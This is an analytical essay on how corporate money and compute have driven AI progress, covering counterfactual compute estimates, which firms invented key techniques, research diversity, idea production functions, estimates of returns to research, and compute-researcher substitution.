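Compute is the easiest item to put numbers on. GPT-4 took almost 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and came out less than three years later. Suppose that companies had never spent more on a training run than GPT-3 cost, and that a dollar had bought 49% more computing power each year. The delay then depends on the algorithms:

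- If better algorithms had still cut the compute needed threefold a year, developers would have matched GPT-4 around April 2025, two years late.
- If the new methods had worked only in runs as large as GPT-4's, developers would have had to wait until computing was 70 times cheaper. That would have taken until about the end of 2030, almost eight years longer than it did.

The truth is probably in between, since some methods help at any scale. The calculation also leaves out the money companies spent inventing the algorithms, and other funders who might have paid for larger runs if companies had not.

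Another way to estimate the effect is to divide the improvement in the best models among its causes. By the formula in Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, growth in training compute produced a little under half of that improvement. If three quarters of the growth in compute came from larger budgets, spending on training runs directly produced about a third of the improvement, or around four ECI points a year.

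This share is too low if algorithmic gains grow with scale, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, because some of the measured algorithmic progress would then also result from buying more compute.

Developers also need compute to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good in small models and fail in large ones. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho writes that training on human feedback and training for reasoning would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites estimates that Chinese companies, like OpenAI, use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. These choices show that developers believe large experiments are worth the money, but that belief is weaker evidence than a measured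 benefit.

### Who invented the methods in leading models

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen traced the methods behind large language models to the organizations that introduced them. They took a list of techniques from a survey of the field and looked for the earliest paper on each. They then checked which of these techniques the developers of the ten largest publicly documented models had reported using by June 2023.

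They found 26 innovations with at least one company behind them. Google, not counting DeepMind, had introduced 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. The ten models used Google's innovations 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. Meta would rank ahead of OpenAI on this second count without one debatable entry, the use of examples in a prompt to show a model what to do.

These counts compare companies with one another, but they can't show how much industry contributed relative to universities because the 26 innovations don't include any from purely academic teams. Adam, a widely used rule for adjusting a network's weights, was excluded for this reason. The analysis also left out GPT-4 and two other large models because their developers had published too little about them.

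Crediting an invention to an employer is difficult. The list credits Google with layer normalization, which Hinton introduced with two co-authors while he was working at both Google and the University of Toronto. The publication database used in another part of the study assigned AlexNet to OpenAI because Sutskever worked there when a journal reprinted the paper in 2017. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen removed that entry by hand because the original paper listed no company affiliation.

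The inventions companies made are better evidence of their importance. Google invented the transformer, and DeepMind found a better balance between model size and training data. These two changes account for most of the estimated efficiency gains in language models up to 2023. Finding this balance required training many models of different sizes, which few universities could have afforded. It is harder to say whether academics would have invented the transformer a few years later if Google had not.

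### Money also followed progress

The deep learning boom started with AlexNet, which came from a university group rather than a corporate lab. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) argue that deep learning attracted large investments once it worked on graphics chips, and that these investments sped up its development by paying for more data and computing infrastructure.

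In this account, corporate money followed success and added to it. Google bought Hinton's company after the ImageNet contest, and the large cloud companies' capital expenditure quadrupled after GPT-4. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI likewise earns a company more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. Spending and AI abilities would rise together in such a loop even if each additional dollar achieved little.

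The fact that spending came before progress does not show that it caused the progress. Investors provide much of the laboratories' money, and they invest based on the progress they expect. If they correctly predict better models next year and invest now, the spending comes before the improvement even if the improvement would have happened without it.

Companies may also have sped up growth in computing power that cheap chips already allowed. If Epoch AI's tentative idea of a compute overhang is right, experiments in the early 2010s used far less hardware than was available, and anyone with a moderate budget could have closed that gap. Corporate money would then have affected when the growth happened more than the eventual result. This argument is much weaker after about 2018, when the largest training runs needed purpose-built clusters.

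### Did companies narrow the field?

Spending can speed up one line of research and slow down others. To test whether AI research had become less varied, Klinger and colleagues sorted the words in preprint abstracts up to August 2020 into more than 500 topics. They counted research as diverse when papers were spread evenly over many topics that rarely appeared together.

In one study, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 by most measures and then stagnated from 2017. The study also compared repeated samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 from other institutions. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, online recommendations and the hardware for deep learning, while academics did more work on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning.

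The institutions with the narrowest research included universities (Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon) as well as companies (Google and Microsoft), though the estimates for individual institutions are very uncertain. Elite universities also work closely with companies, which could be a cause of their narrow focus or a result of shared interests. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and do not claim that companies caused the stagnation.

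Papers with company authors were cited 26.5 times on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. The difference remained about twofold after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic, year and the number of institutions involved. Companies may have steered other researchers towards their own interests, or they may simply have published more useful results, and citation counts are not enough to determine which.

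Deep learning has kept improving since 2020, so concentrating research on it has not visibly slowed progress on benchmarks. The harm would appear later, if deep learning reached a limit and few people had worked on alternatives. Neural networks were once a neglected alternative, which is the best historical argument for keeping some variety. But Klinger and colleagues concede that variety can also be a sign of inertia, if academics stay with older methods because they lack the skills or equipment for newer ones.

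### How economists measure returns to research

Economists describe the link between research effort and results with an idea production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency, such as how little compute the software needs for a given result, and the left side is the growth rate of $A$. $I$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much a larger effort helps at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder further improvements become as efficiency rises.

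The returns to research are $r = \lambda/\beta$. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the growth of $I^{\lambda}$ must offset the decline of $A^{-\beta}$. This happens when the growth rate of efficiency is $r$ times that of research effort. Doubling cumulative research effort then multiplies efficiency by $2^r$.

| Returns $r$ | Efficiency after effort doubles | Efficiency after effort grows tenfold | Effort needed for a tenfold gain |
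|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 3.2× | 100× |
| 1 | 2× | 10× | 10× |
| 2 | 4× | 100× | 3.2× |

If companies made cumulative research effort ten times what it would have been without them, algorithms are between 3.2 and 100 times as efficient as they would have been, depending on which of these values is right.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

A positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found this in 2020 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth required more and more research effort.

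Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so $r$ is 1 and a constant effort adds the same amount of efficiency every year. Ten researchers at a hypothetical laboratory raise efficiency from 1 to 2 in the first year, to 3 in the second and to 4 in the third. The growth rate falls from 100% to 50% and then to 33%. To double efficiency every year, the laboratory must double its effort every year.

Rising budgets can therefore be needed to sustain progress without visibly accelerating it. If $r$ is 1, growth in research effort of 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold would eventually have slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. Someone who saw only the actual, steady trend might conclude that the additional money had achieved nothing.

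### Estimates for machine learning

Erdil and colleagues estimated $r$ for several kinds of software. For Stockfish, the chess engine, the estimate was about 0.83. The other results had wide 90% intervals:

| Area | 90% interval for $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 0.25–3.10 |

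*GATE* (2025), a model of how automation by AI could affect the economy, summarizes Erdil and colleagues' results as returns of around 1.25.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, added language models. When they used the number of published papers as the measure of effort, their central estimate was above 1 but very uncertain. They also made a calculation from OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient. With compute making up two thirds of research costs, the natural logarithms of these factors give

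$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.3 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Cunningham and colleagues also get about 1, based on threefold yearly growth in both effort and efficiency. Both results rest on the assumption of threefold yearly algorithmic progress, so they are not independent. If progress were instead tenfold a year, as Anson Ho more recently guessed, the OpenAI calculation would give about 2.

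These estimates could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's progress depends on ideas from universities and other companies as well as its own staff and computers. Outside research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would raise $r$. But if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, the calculation overstates how much research effort contributed, and the true $r$ is lower.

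Erdil and colleagues identify a more basic weakness. Often, no available measure of effort explains the data significantly better than setting $\lambda$ to zero, which assumes that effort makes no difference. Effort and efficiency both tend to rise smoothly, so their histories contain little information about what would happen if effort changed. The result therefore doesn't show that research is useless.

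Much of the interest in $r$ comes from a debate about AI systems that do AI research. If such systems could fully replace human researchers and $r$ were above 1, each gain in efficiency would allow more or better automated researchers, and progress could accelerate without any growth in spending. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

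Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. Even that gain works out to only 9% for each of the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This rough calculation suggests that progress still depended on a growing supply of people and compute, although the productivity gain per point appears to be rising.

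### Can researchers replace compute?

The effect of corporate money also depends on whether a laboratory with little compute can make up for it with more or better researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, from how the laboratories responded when compute became cheaper relative to researchers:

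$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

$K$ is research compute, $H$ the number of staff, $w$ their wage and $p$ the price of compute. If $\sigma$ is above 1, people and compute can largely replace each other. If it is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, so doubling the number of researchers without adding compute does not increase output.

The first version of the analysis gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, so a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 28% more compute per employee. The second version was based on the assumption that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Computing became cheaper, but those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive. This version gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

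The first result implies that laboratories with less money for chips could have hired more people and lost little, while the second implies that a shortage of compute would have held back progress almost regardless of how many researchers they employed. The assumption behind the second result fits reports that many ideas fail only at large scale, but the data can't confirm it. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that both estimates could be wrong if that ratio changed much over time.

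Even a moderate dependence on compute would limit how much additional researchers could speed up software progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online article, considers a case in which people and compute are only slightly harder to substitute for each other than in the standard economic model. An unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold at most. Researchers can also slow each other down. In a July 2026 report described in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well laboratories can divide research among many workers and combine the results.

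### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

Better evidence would come from cases in which laboratories received more or less money for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For example, a study could compare Chinese and American laboratories before and after each change in US export rules on AI chips. Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, a short delay for developers with restricted access to the best chips. But Chinese developers can learn from published American methods and from the models themselves, so the gap shows how restrictions affect catching up and is only weak evidence of how fast the best models would improve if everyone had less compute.

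Sudden changes in funding are another possible source of evidence. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 allowed OpenAI to train much larger models, but Microsoft chose OpenAI because it looked promising, so OpenAI might have outperformed other labs even without the money. Public computing programs might offer a fairer comparison. Canada's national platform cannot meet academic demand for GPUs. If it ranked applications, researchers who narrowly received computing time should resemble those who narrowly missed out, and any later difference in their results would be good evidence of what compute contributes. However, the findings might not apply to the training runs companies pay for, which are far larger than university projects.

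xAI used far more compute to train Grok 3 than Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Grok 3 did not have a comparable lead in ability. That shows how much skill and data matter, although the two companies differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of xAI's extra compute. The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that researchers with small budgets can also develop useful methods, though many of its gains came from research that others had already published.

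Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how many useful innovations each group finds. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories ask their managers how much faster the laboratory would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but from people who make such choices regularly. A randomized experiment would be more convincing, but testing whether its results hold for the largest models would require enough compute to train one.
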